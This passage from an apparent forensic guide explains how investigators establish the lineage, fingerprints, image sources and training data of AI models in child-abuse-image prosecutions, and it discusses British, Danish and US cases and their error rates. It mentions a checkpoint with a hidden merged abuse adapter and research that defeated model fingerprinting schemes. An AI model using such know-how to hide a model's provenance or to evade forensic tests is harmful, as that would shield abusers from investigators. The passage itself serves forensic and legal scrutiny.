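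The examiner should also preserve the base model, software and settings found with the adapter. The same adapter can behave differently on two base models, so the record should include the hash of the exact base model. A name such as "Stable Diffusion 1.5" is too vague, because people have published many altered versions. The record should also include the software version, the strength at which the user loaded the adapter, any other adapters loaded with it, and the random seed, a number that fixes the noise from which an image starts. A defence expert needs these details to repeat a test and check whether the laboratory's own setup produced the result.

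The installed program can also be evidence. Nelson used ordinary 3D modelling software with an AI function that transferred faces from photographs. Rackham explains that the police had never seen the software in such a case, so they examined it while it was running and asked its developers for help. The developers showed them which traces in the code would reveal that someone had used the face-transfer plugin. The police could then identify pictures made from photographs of real children, even when the photographs were missing.

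### What an innocent developer could produce

A developer accused of building a prohibited adapter can use the same kinds of records to show that it is lawful. A costume designer might present her folder of historical clothing pictures, a list of the museums they came from, the captions, the configuration file, the training log and her emails with a client. Copies held by someone else are the most persuasive. If she uploaded the adapter and its training pictures to a hosting site a year before the investigation, the site's records show that she did not assemble the files in response to the investigation. A folder that exists only on her computer is less persuasive, because she could have removed pictures from it.

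Many innocent people will have no such records, because hobbyists delete training folders to save space and much of the software they use records very little. A court that treated missing records as a sign of guilt would penalise people for ordinary habits.

If the records survive, an expert can test them by training the adapter again. With the same pictures, base model, settings and random seed, the new adapter should be very close to the disputed one. It may not be identical, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, and the rounding errors build up. The expert would therefore also need to train some adapters with a few extra pictures, to learn whether the comparison could detect an omission of that size. Retraining an adapter takes little computing time, and it raises no legal difficulty for a developer whose pictures are lawful.

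Researchers have worked on more formal versions of this test, called "proof of learning" and "proof of training data". The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, together with hashes of the data used in each stretch. A verifier picks some of the stretches, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. The verifier does not have to trust the developer about the whole run, because the developer cannot know in advance which stretches the verifier will repeat.

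The verifier has to allow a margin for rounding errors, and a small amount of undisclosed data might fit inside it. Researchers have found ways to forge the records that some early schemes accepted. The developer also has to save everything during training, which few hobbyists would think to do. Even a perfect proof would show only which model the new one came from and what data it was trained on, so it would not clear someone who had trained an abuse adapter on lawful photographs.

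### Prosecutions so far

No known conviction in Britain, Denmark or the United States has depended on an analysis of a model's weights. The known prosecutions concern images, and the model comes up, if at all, only to explain how the accused made them. There may be unreported exceptions, because courts do not publish every judgment and a guilty plea often leaves no account of the technical evidence. The lack of known cases in Britain is partly due to timing, because the model of Olivia was legal in the UK when the IWF wrote about it in 2024, and section 46A came later.

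A Danish court came closest to ruling on what a model had been trained on. In January 2025 the district court in Randers (Retten i Randers, 2025) convicted a man of making, possessing and distributing abuse images. He had 36,209 AI-generated pictures and had earned at least 3,329 euros, partly through paid subscriptions. He accepted the facts but argued that the images were lawful. The court used his chat messages, including one in which he predicted that he would be in jail within a year, to show that he had at least recognised the images might be illegal.

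He had also written that some models used by other people in the chat were custom-trained on real abuse images, but this claim was second-hand and did not concern a model he had trained himself. The court found no basis for concluding that the models in the case had been trained on real abuse images. This did not affect his guilt, since Danish law covers realistic images of children who do not exist, but the judges gave it significant weight when they suspended 12 months of his 15-month sentence.

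A police witness told the appeal court that he had tried to make pornographic pictures with a model that had not been trained on any, and had failed. He concluded that only models trained on pornography can produce it. But he could not say whether a model trained on adult pornography and drawings of children could produce pornographic images of children, which the court would have needed to know. If such a model can combine the two, its ability to produce abuse images does not prove that anyone trained it on them. The court voted five to one to raise the sentence to 18 months, with none suspended. The majority relied on the scale of the distribution and the profit, and did not decide what the models had been trained on.

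In the American case, *United States v. Anderegg*, the government alleges that a software engineer installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that let it depict genitals. It also alleges that he wrote prompts to exclude adults from the pictures and explained his method in messages to a minor. All four charges concern images or sending them to a child, not the components. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because Supreme Court precedent protects the private possession of obscene material at home when no real child is involved. The other three charges stand but have not gone to trial.

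The alleged components would be poor evidence of a tool made for CSAM. NBC News' *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* reports a very similarly worded allegation that other Stable Diffusion users had made the add-ons and specialised them in producing genitals. People who make such files may well want them for adult pornography. The connection to children comes from the prompts, which the accused wrote himself.

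Records can greatly change a prosecution even when nobody has fine-tuned a model, as in the Nelson case. His pictures looked like cartoons, which English law would normally treat as prohibited images, a less serious category than indecent photographs. The police and prosecutors agreed to treat a picture as an indecent photograph if files or chats showed that he had derived it from a real one. Rackham reports that they put 1,807 of his pictures in the more serious category. Another 1,391 stayed in the lesser one because no source photograph could be traced. Nelson pleaded guilty to 16 charges and received 18 years in prison with a further six on extended licence, according to the CPS's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*.

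Juries have also convicted on prompts and browsing records. In June 2026, a Springfield jury took about 50 minutes to convict a man of this kind of offense. It had heard that data from his image files showed he had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused children. The Justice Department says his computer also held web searches for CSAM. He used someone else's online service, so there may have been no model on his computer to examine.

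Prosecutors sometimes make claims about training data that no court has tested. A man in Paisley, Scotland, pleaded guilty to making abuse images with a legitimate app. *Paisley man made child abuse images using Artificial Intelligence app*, published by the Scottish prosecution service (COPFS), says that the AI drew on a "digital library" of hundreds of real abuse pictures. A diffusion model does not look up pictures in a library when it makes an image. If the prosecutors meant that the app's model had learned from those pictures, they were making a serious claim about the company that built it. The prompts and images found on the man's storage device could not prove that claim.

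## Lineage: which model a file descends from

A file's header or training log identifies its base model only if somebody recorded the name and nobody changed it. On Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, uploaders can leave the base-model field blank, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60 percent of the models there document no parent. An examiner may therefore have to work out a model's ancestry by comparing it with possible ancestors. Several methods do this without any mark that a developer planted or registered in advance.

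A model descends from another if somebody made it by changing the other model's weights, for example by fine-tuning them, merging an adapter into them or compressing the file. Two models are also related if they share an ancestor.

Models can resemble each other without being related. Two developers who start from different random weights but train on the same pictures may end up with models that produce similar images. A developer can also train a new network to imitate an existing model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model may behave much like the old one without containing any of its weights. Investigators need to distinguish these cases from fine-tuning because someone who fine-tuned a known abuse model must have had a copy of it. Someone who imitated the model may only have seen its outputs, and someone who trained on the same data may never have come across it.

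### Comparing outputs

If a suspect model runs on someone else's server, an examiner can compare only its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. It measures whether a suspect language model's outputs match those of a candidate parent more often than those of unrelated models.

The tester draws a set of short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious continuation. Almost every model would continue "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt is no evidence of descent. The tester then sends each prompt to both models and records the first token (a word or part of a word) each produces. The similarity, μ, is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

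Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so μ means little on its own. To get a baseline, the tester measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models. These should have a similar purpose to the candidate parent, but the suspect must not descend from any of them.

Suppose the suspect model's outputs match the candidate's on 42 percent of 1,000 prompts, and match those of three controls on 35, 30 and 28 percent. For each control, a standard z-test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two true match rates were equal. For the closest control, the p-value is about 0.0007.

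Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits when there are more comparisons. With three controls and an overall limit of 5 percent, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next no more than 0.025, and the largest no more than 0.05. The tester reports descent only if all three pass, as they do here. If the closest control had agreed with the suspect 40 percent of the time, its p-value would have been about 0.18, and the tester would not have reported descent.

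Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections with more than 600 public models between them. With 3,000 prompts per model, their test found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent–child pairs (its recall), and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it reported were correct (its precision). The remaining 5 to 10 percent is not the false positive rate, because precision also depends on how many of the tested models had a parent among the candidates. Precision was close to 100 percent when the tester named one suspected parent in advance instead of searching a list.

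Using more prompts finds more true descendants but also produces more false matches. In the larger and more varied collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56 to 77 percent and lowered precision from 95 to 92 percent. Precision falls because more prompts make smaller gaps statistically significant. In the example above, even the gap between 42 and 40 percent would be significant with 10,000 prompts, with a p-value of about 0.002. That gap would be real, but similar training data could have caused it rather than descent, and the 5 percent limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts.

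The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 percent in one collection and below 10 percent in the other. Two medical models built independently may give similar answers because both were trained on medicine, and a tester who uses only general-purpose models as controls could mistake that similarity for evidence that one descends from the other. A defence expert should ask which controls the examiner used and why. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the model's maker was not trying to defeat the test.

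A developer who kept the training data and a record of its order can run a stronger test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact statistical tests that use these records to check whether another language model was trained independently of the developer's own. Police would need the developer's cooperation, but the developer could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

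### Comparing weights

An examiner who has both models' weights can look directly for values that one inherited from the other. But any two trained networks of the same design share some structure, which a careless comparison could mistake for ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) therefore removes this shared structure before comparing the weights.

The method applies to networks made of residual blocks, which include most modern language models. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest case, the block applies one weight matrix, W_in, to its input and uses another, W_out, to produce the correction. The product M = W_out · W_in is a d × d matrix that roughly describes how the block's output depends on its input.

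Training gives these tables a strong diagonal, the line of numbers from the top left corner to the bottom right. Thakur and Khoury found this in every language model family they examined, whatever the training data, so a strong diagonal is evidence that a network has been trained but not of which model it descends from. When they tried to detect ancestry from this feature alone, the AUROC was 0.417, slightly worse than guessing.

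To remove it, they calculate the average of the diagonal numbers and subtract that average from each of them:

E = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose one model's table has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5), and an unrelated model's has the rows (−4, 2) and (−1, −4). The two tables, treated as lists of four numbers, have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means proportional. Both diagonals average −4. Subtracting that average from each diagonal entry changes the first table to (1, 1) and (2, −1) and the second to (0, 2) and (−1, 0), and their similarity becomes exactly zero. The effect is much smaller in real networks. For small GPT-2-style models, the subtraction reduced the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

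Thakur and Khoury then match the blocks of the two models and average the similarities into one score. They also compare the reference model with several independently trained models, and call the suspect related if its score is higher than all of theirs.

The new score had an AUROC of 1.0 on two benchmarks of small models, with 52 and 45 pairs. In the GPT-2 benchmark, the lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855, for a model with 70 percent of its weights deleted. Distilled models scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated ones, so the method separates descent from imitation. But these benchmarks were easy enough that a plain comparison of the raw weights also had an AUROC of 1.0 on both. When a model's weights had been rearranged in ways that left its output unchanged, the plain comparison lost most of its signal, while the new score stayed the same.

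The method also worked on ten public models with the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. Two of the three known LLaMA-2 7B descendants scored above 0.99. The third, CodeLlama, scored 0.336 because Meta had trained it much further on computer code. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

Even such a wide gap doesn't support a very small error rate when the comparison includes only seven models. If a suspect model scores higher than n independent models, the method's formal p-value is at most 1/(n + 1), which for seven models is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. An expert could fairly testify that the scores were far apart, but not that the error rate is one in a million. Thakur and Khoury describe the result as a similarity score and "not a legal determination".

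*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses the shortage of comparison models by simulating them. Its main test checks whether two models started from independent random weights. It generates simulated copies that would be as likely as the real model if the starting weights were independent, then checks whether the real pair is more alike than the copies. This gives an exact p-value whatever data the models learned from, provided that certain assumptions about their design and training hold. A second test works without those assumptions and can identify which components two models share, but its p-values are not exact.

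### Direction and family trees

A similarity score between two models is the same whichever was made first, so it cannot identify the parent. Sometimes ordinary evidence, such as a publication date, is enough, because a base model published in 2022 can't descend from a file made in 2026. The parent is harder to identify in a folder of undated, unlabelled models, or when several forum members have improved a file and passed it on.

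Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover the direction from what each language model has learned. Fine-tuning a model on translation makes it assign a higher probability to the translations it trained on, and its descendants inherit much of that increase. For each pair of models, their method, TRACE-Edge, measures the difference in average log-probability on examples of each task. If one model is the other's parent, there should be a single large increase, for the task on which the child was trained, and little change elsewhere. The score is therefore

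s = (largest increase) − max(second-largest increase, size of the largest decrease)

In this invented example, the suspect's parent was trained to write summaries, and someone then fine-tuned it on translation to make the suspect. Someone else made two of the candidates by fine-tuning the suspect or its parent on mathematics.

| True relation of the candidate to the suspect | Translation | Summaries | Mathematics | Score |
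|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Grandparent | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sibling | +0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Child | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The parent has the highest score. After scoring every pair in both directions, TRACE-Edge finds the tree with the highest total.

In tests on 25 trees of seven or nine models each, the method named the right parent for 74 percent of models when the testers had the actual training examples. Picking a parent at random would be right less than 17 percent of the time. With other examples of the same tasks, the figure fell to 55.8 percent, not much better than the 50.7 percent of a simpler method that compares only outputs. The testers also knew three things that police who seize a few files from a chain of anonymous makers would not: which model was the root of each tree, which tasks its makers had used, and that no model was missing.

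Having the weights makes it easier to identify which models are linked. Ogawa and colleagues report that linking the models with the closest weights recovered every parent–child link in their trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent. An earlier method, MoTHer, also estimates which is the parent, using statistics of the weights. A reconstructed tree can help investigators decide which files to examine next, but an accuracy of 74 percent under favourable conditions is too low for an expert to tell a court that one particular file is the parent of another.

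### Image models

Most of this research concerns language models. The most relevant results for Stable Diffusion come from Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. They take the weights of a parent (θ_P) and a possible child (θ_C) and use the difference to build a third model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ₀ is the weights from which the parent's training started. The third model represents what fine-tuning changed. All three models process the same 1,000 ordinary photographs while the software records their internal activity. If the child came from the parent, what the child kept and what fine-tuning changed should together account for the parent's activity. A small network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known, scores how well this combination matches the parent's activity.

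Shang and colleagues collected 30 versions of Stable Diffusion 2 and made 200 fine-tunes from them, half with LoRA and half with DreamBooth, another common way to teach a model a new subject. The method recognised 99 to 100 percent of true descendants. Its false positive rate was 2 percent, compared with 20 to 23 percent on the same models for an older method that compares weights. The new method uses lawful photographs and reads the model's internal activity, so an examiner might be able to apply it to a suspected CSAM model without generating any images. But the experiment included only Stable Diffusion 2 and its derivatives, so the 2 percent figure may not hold for other image models.

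Similarity also falls with each generation. In one family of image classifiers, parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57 and great-grandparents 0.39 to 0.45, while unrelated models scored below about 0.2. A middling score could mean a distant ancestor, or a closer one if someone heavily changed the descendant.

For online services, an examiner has to compare images. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, use vague and unusual prompts, such as one for "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal". The prompt doesn't specify the animal, and later fine-tuning is unlikely to have changed which animals the model tends to draw in response, because the fine-tuning data rarely contains such a combination. They generated 30 images for each of 42 prompts, for about $50 per model, and compared how often each kind of animal or object appeared. The method matched all 13 fine-tunes to the correct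 family out of six. However, every model in the experiment belonged to one of the six families, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly assign a model from outside these families to one of them.

In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) also tried to recognise models from outside the lineage. Their test collects 1,000 images from one prompt and estimates, for each image, the number of independent ways in which similar images vary. The pattern of these estimates serves as the model's signature. The test separated five adapters of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from five other models with an AUROC of 0.855, and from the unmodified base model with an AUROC of 1.000. At the chosen threshold, however, it still classified a food-picture adapter as the base model.

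The test wrongly identified Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a relative of version 1.5. It made the same mistake when the base model was Kandinsky 2.1, from a different developer. Cheung and colleagues attribute the Kandinsky error to overlapping training data, since both models learned from parts of the large web dataset LAION-5B. That would mean the test mistook shared data for shared ancestry. The test also poses a legal problem. To detect an adapter, it needs many images generated from a prompt that describes the adapter's subject, so testing a suspected CSAM service could mean asking it to produce CSAM.

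An examiner can trace a full fine-tune or merged checkpoint to its base model by comparing the complete models. But a separate adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, so the examiner has to identify the base model from the file's header, the shapes of its matrices and the other files on the computer.

### Models with several parents

Users of image models often merge several fine-tunes, so a seized file may have no single parent. The simplest merge is a weighted average. In a merge of 70 percent model A and 30 percent model B, each weight is 0.7 times A's weight plus 0.3 times B's. Bin Adil and Aamir fingerprint a model by sampling its weights at fixed positions, so a merge's fingerprint is the same weighted average of its parents' fingerprints, and an examiner with both parents can solve for the proportions. In their best-known result, which covers ordinary descent rather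 than merging, they identified the correct parent for all 13 language models whose parent was among the eight candidates.

The calculation works only if the examiner has the right candidates. If someone merged two rank-32 adapters into a base model, subtracting the base leaves their sum, a change of rank 64 at most. Infinitely many pairs of rank-32 changes have that same sum, so nobody can recover the original adapters from it without already having at least one.

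A file's high similarity to several models does not prove that each contributed to it directly. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares patterns in how language models attend to their input, reports similarities above 0.95 between one merged model and its three parents. All three parents were fine-tunes of the same base model, Mistral 7B, so some of that similarity is probably due to the common ancestor. In another case, developers trained a LLaMA-2 model to imitate the combined outputs of itself and two unrelated models. *AttnDiff* reports similarities of about 0.8 between the trained model and the two unrelated ones, while a direct comparison of weights gave 0.02 and 0. The lower figures are right by the definition of lineage used here, because the two models contributed behaviour but no weights.

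Databases of model ancestry can also omit parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, to avoid counting the same model several times. That is reasonable for statistics, but if someone merged a popular landscape model with an obscure abuse model, a police database built this way would list only the landscape model.

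### What descent adds to a case

Once examiners know which base model a file descends from, they can subtract its weights to isolate what somebody changed, though what the change encodes is a separate question. They need the exact release, not just the model family, because subtracting Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a descendant of version 1.5 would mix the new training with the differences between the two releases. If the change was a merged LoRA adapter, examiners can also use the subtraction to check that they have the right base model, because the difference should then have a low rank, apart from small rounding errors, and almost certainly won't if the base is wrong.

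Lineage can also show that a child model inherited an unlawful trait. Later training tends to preserve behavior unrelated to its data, which is why Lee and colleagues' vague prompts still work after fine-tuning. If a parent could produce abuse images, a child fine-tuned on something unrelated may well retain that ability. An examiner who finds such an ability in a seized model should therefore test the parent for it too. If it is equally strong there, the child's maker probably didn't add it.

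Suppose a woman who wants a model that paints herons downloads a popular checkpoint, described as good for realistic photographs, and fine-tunes it on 300 pictures of birds. Neither she nor most of its other users know that the uploader had merged an adapter for CSAM into it. A lineage test would correctly link her model to the checkpoint, and an examination might find that her model had inherited the unlawful capability. But the test result would be the same for every other hobbyist who started from that checkpoint, so descent is no evidence that she knew about the hidden adapter or intended to make abuse images.

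The case would be different if she had downloaded the checkpoint from an abuse forum, under a title that described its use, and had asked there how to improve it. The lineage result would then corroborate her messages by confirming that she built on the file she asked about.

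## Fingerprints: identifying a model or the source of an image

A fingerprint is a mark or response pattern that someone planted in a model or registered in advance so that others can recognise the model later. Lineage tests, by contrast, look for similarities that nobody planned. Developers mostly use fingerprints to catch people who copy their models without permission, but police could use one to check whether an online service runs a known abuse model.

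Image attribution identifies which model or adapter made an image. It usually relies on faint traces that a model leaves in all its images without anyone planting them. An investigator might use it to link a seized image to an adapter on a suspect's computer.

### Recognising a model by its responses

A language model's fingerprint can be a set of secret queries paired with responses that only that model should give. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a developer can train the model to give these responses, or search the finished model for queries it already answers unusually. They cite Llama3-V, which was released in 2024 without credit to the model it came from. Public scrutiny using query tests eventually led to its withdrawal.

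For an image generator, the mark can be in the images it produces. *PALADIN* (2025) describes such a mark and reports that edits strong enough to cause errors in reading the mark also reduced image quality.

A registered test can have a calculable chance of an accidental match. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, designed one for image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. It works as follows:

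1. The developer chooses a signature of 256 bits, for example a small logo of 16 by 16 black or white squares.
2. The developer prepares 256 pairs of pictures, each made up of an ordinary picture and a slightly altered copy. If the model responds almost identically to both, the pair counts as a 1. If the responses differ by more than a set amount, it counts as a 0.
3. The developer adjusts the alterations until the model's 256 results spell out the logo, then registers the model, the pictures and the logo with a neutral verifier, who records the date.
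4. The verifier later sends the same pictures to a suspect model and counts the bits that differ from the logo. Up to 80 may differ, because fine-tuning a copied model can change some of its responses.

Suppose that each bit from an unrelated model is like a coin flip. About 128 of the 256 bits will then be wrong, and the chance of 80 or fewer wrong bits is

P = [C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,80)] / 2²⁵⁶

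where C(256,d) is the number of ways to choose which d bits are wrong. This comes to just under one in a billion. The length of the signature makes the difference: with only 10 bits and 3 errors allowed, the chance would be 176/1,024, or 17 percent.

The test recognised all 48 copied or modified models, and the worst match had about 58 wrong bits. It flagged none of 144 comparisons with unrelated models, while five older query-based methods flagged between 4 and 40 percent of them. Zero false matches in 144 comparisons is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent, so the one-in-a-billion figure depends on the coin-flip assumption. Unrelated models did get roughly half the bits wrong on average, as the assumption predicts, but that doesn't show that the bits are independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, accidental matches are more likely. The main experiments also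 used small models that classify flowers and dog breeds, so the error rates may be different for image generators.

### False claims

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a dishonest accuser who designs the test can produce apparently valid evidence against a model that someone else built independently. As a crude example, an accuser could register the query "To be or not to" with the response "be", which almost every language model would give. Liu and colleagues used a subtler method on image classifiers, altering pictures so that many independently trained models respond to them in the same way.

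Their false claims succeeded against all six schemes they tried when they set the thresholds at a realistic level. One target was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service whose weights and training data they had never seen. It gave the registered response to about 68 percent of the test pictures. Five of the schemes count such responses, and their realistic thresholds ranged from 3 to 56 percent, so all five would have identified Amazon's model as stolen.

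Registering a test in advance solves only part of this problem. The dated record prevents an accuser from examining a rival's model and then designing a test to fit it, but the accuser can still register a test that fits most models before the rival's model exists.

Liu and colleagues suggest having a neutral judge train several unrelated models and run the accuser's test on them. If the test identifies those as stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. The judge could also create the test. This can wait until there is a dispute if the test uses a response pattern found in a finished model, but if it uses a planted mark, the judge has to choose the mark before every release.

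FIT-Print addresses the problem by fixing the required result in advance. A model's responses to the test pictures must form a particular logo, so pictures to which every model responds alike are no longer enough. Shao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by preparing test pictures on several unrelated models at once, but this hardly improved the match with other independent models. Because the developer still prepares the pictures, a court would have good reason to want a neutral party to try them on unrelated models as well.

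The same applies to a police laboratory that registers fingerprints of known abuse models. A defence expert should ask who chose the test, when they registered it and whether they tried it on unrelated models trained on lawful adult pornography.

Fingerprints can also fail to identify a copied model. Nasery and colleagues defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes for language models while leaving the models useful. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a suspect model is unrelated to the registered one.

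### Tracing an image to its source

One way to trace an image is to train a classifier on pictures from each candidate model. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, cut each picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. A small network estimates which model produced each square, and the software averages these estimates. The network relies more on fine texture than on the picture's content. When the researchers transferred this texture to other pictures in one experiment, the network misidentified the source, so a match does not rule out forgery.

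An examiner who has the candidate models' weights can instead measure how well each model accounts for the picture. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. The first passes the picture through each model family's autoencoder, which compresses images and decodes them again. A family's own pictures respond to this differently from other pictures. This step identifies only the family, because fine-tunes of one base model often share an autoencoder. The second step adds noise to the compressed picture and has each model in the family estimate that noise, as it did in training. The model with the smallest error after calibration is the likely source.

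| Study | Candidate sources | Unknown sources allowed? | Pictures attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livne and colleagues | 25 generators | In a separate test | 98.9% |
| Dayal and colleagues | 10 models of one design | No | 99.0% on familiar subjects, 88.6% on unfamiliar ones |
| Wang and colleagues (*DNA*) | 24 models in six families | Only for whole families | 89.1% |

*Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (Dayal, Garg and Sen, 2026) is the study most relevant to fine-tunes. Its classifier chose among ten candidate models, which were Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion) and nine fine-tunes of it. All the pictures had only light JPEG compression. On unfamiliar subjects, the classifier correctly identified only about 70 percent of the pictures from Juggernaut, a fine-tune for realistic photographs. It attributed 15 percent of Juggernaut's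 pictures to RealVis, another fine-tune with a very similar style.

The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar subjects is a particular problem in abuse cases. To avoid generating CSAM, an examiner might train the classifier on lawful pictures from a suspect adapter and then apply it to the seized abuse images. The training pictures would not include that subject, so the classifier's accuracy on lawful pictures could be a poor guide to its accuracy on the seized images.

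### When the true source is missing

Suppose the police find an abuse image and three adapters on a man's computer, but the image came from a fourth adapter that he never had. A classifier that can choose only among those three will wrongly attribute the image to one of them. Its accuracy in tests where the true source was always one of the options does not measure the risk of this error.

Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 17 generators and tested it on pictures from those and ten others, repeating this with five random selections of generators. The classifier rejected a picture as "unknown" if its confidence fell below a threshold set to accept 95 percent of pictures from known sources. It rejected 99 percent of the pictures from Imagen 4, a Google model it had not been trained on. But it wrongly attributed between 63 and 92 percent of the pictures from four SDXL fine-tunes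 to models it had been trained on. The wrongly identified model is usually closely related to the true source, and in a criminal case it might be an innocent person's fine-tune.

Few methods handle unknown sources well. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) found little earlier work that allowed for them, and most of that work dealt with an older kind of generator or identified a model's design rather than the specific model. *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (2026) presents a method that works only if the true source is in its registry, and describes unknown sources as an open problem.

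There is even less evidence about adapters. Cheung and colleagues note that the closest study before theirs covered only four adaptations of one base model. Their own test compares large batches of images, so it cannot trace a single seized picture, and it does not identify which adapter a service uses. The result also depends on the adapter's strength, which the operator sets. The test linked every adapted model to its base at low strength, but at full strength or above it often classified adapters for X-rays and satellite pictures as unrelated models.

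### Compression and editing

Social media sites and messaging apps often shrink and recompress pictures, which removes some of the fine texture that carries the traces. When Livne and colleagues removed the finer half of the detail from test pictures, the score of a classifier trained only on clean pictures fell from 98.9 to 13.8 percent. A classifier also trained on compressed, blurred and resized copies scored 83.3 percent. An examiner therefore needs to know what kinds of altered pictures a classifier was trained on. The researchers used only one alteration at a time in training, but a picture that has passed through several forums may have been resized and recompressed repeatedly.

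Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, designed a method for altered pictures. It passes a picture through one model's autoencoder twice and compares how the coarse and fine detail change each time. They tested it on seven models under 35 conditions, including JPEG compression, blur and cropping. The average AUROC was 0.97 when the method had sample images from the competing models, and 0.88 when it had samples from the target model alone. On pictures processed by three social media platforms, the figures were 0.97 and 0.86. The results are useful for choosing which images to investigate, but AUROC is not a false positive rate. The method also relies on the autoencoder, so it may not separate two fine-tunes that share one.

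### Marks and matches in a criminal case

Offenders' adapters rarely carry a mark planted by anyone else. Wang and colleagues point out that planting one requires control over the model's weights or over how it generates images. Someone who trains an adapter at home controls both, and has no reason to add a mark that would help the police. A seller might, however, mark his files to catch people who resell them, and that mark could later connect him to the files.

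A base model may well carry its developer's mark. Some schemes embed the mark in the decoder, the part that turns the compressed image into a visible one. An ordinary adapter leaves the decoder unchanged, so the mark can survive when someone loads an abuse adapter. Finding the mark in an abuse image would show that the image probably came from that base model, which thousands of other people may also use. It would not identify the adapter or show that the base model's developer did anything wrong.

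Image attribution has a similar limit, because every copy of an adapter leaves the same traces. If a man downloaded an adapter from a forum, a perfect match between that adapter and an abuse image would not show whether he or another member made the image. Investigators would need his prompts or the software's history to connect him to the image.

A match therefore identifies a model or the source of an image, but it does not by itself show what the model was made for. If a stranger used the costume designer's lawful adapter to make an abuse image, a reliable test could correctly trace the image to that adapter.

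## Training data: what the model learned from

Tracing a model's ancestry or matching it to an image does not establish which pictures someone trained it on. The training data can affect the sentence as well as the verdict, as it did at first in the Danish case. A training folder and a log may be enough to show which pictures were used. Investigators who have only the weights and a set of known abuse images have to test whether the model responds to those images as it would to images from its training data.

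Three methods can support different claims about a model's training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in the data. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many items to test whether a collection was. Data extraction makes the model reproduce a training item so closely that coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Dataset inference can give strong evidence that a model learned from a series of photographs without showing which ones, so a prosecutor who needs to prove that someone used a picture of a particular child to train the model may need more evidence.

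### Testing one picture

The usual membership test for a diffusion model repeats one step of its training. The examiner adds noise to the disputed picture, has the model estimate the noise and measures the error. Training reduces this error for pictures in the training set, so an unusually small error suggests that the disputed picture was one of them. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) explains that the amount of noise matters, because too little makes the estimate easy for any picture and too much makes it hard. The examiner needs a copy of the disputed picture but does not have to generate any images.

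*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports early tests that identified every training picture while wrongly flagging 0.01 percent of other pictures, though this became harder with more training pictures. Dubiński and colleagues found that earlier successes often came from toy models or datasets. They tried four tests on eight large diffusion models, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of other pictures. Guessing would catch 1 percent of training pictures at that threshold. The best result on any model was 5.6 percent, and no test averaged more than 2.2 percent.

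### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

Researchers measured those error rates on models whose training data they knew, but in a dispute nobody outside the developer knows what the model was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes it impossible to bound a membership test's false positive rate for a large commercial model.

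They treat the accusation as a hypothesis test. Imagine that a developer collects a training set that includes the disputed item, x, and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training the model, f. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed it. The examiner calculates a score, T(f, x), such as the model's error on x, and reports a finding if the score falls in a chosen range, S. The false positive rate is

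FPR = Pr[T(f, x) is in S, given that f was trained without x]

Because training involves chance, the probability covers all the models that could have resulted from training without the disputed item. To measure it, an examiner would have to train many models on all the data except that item, which requires the developer's full dataset and methods and a great deal of money.

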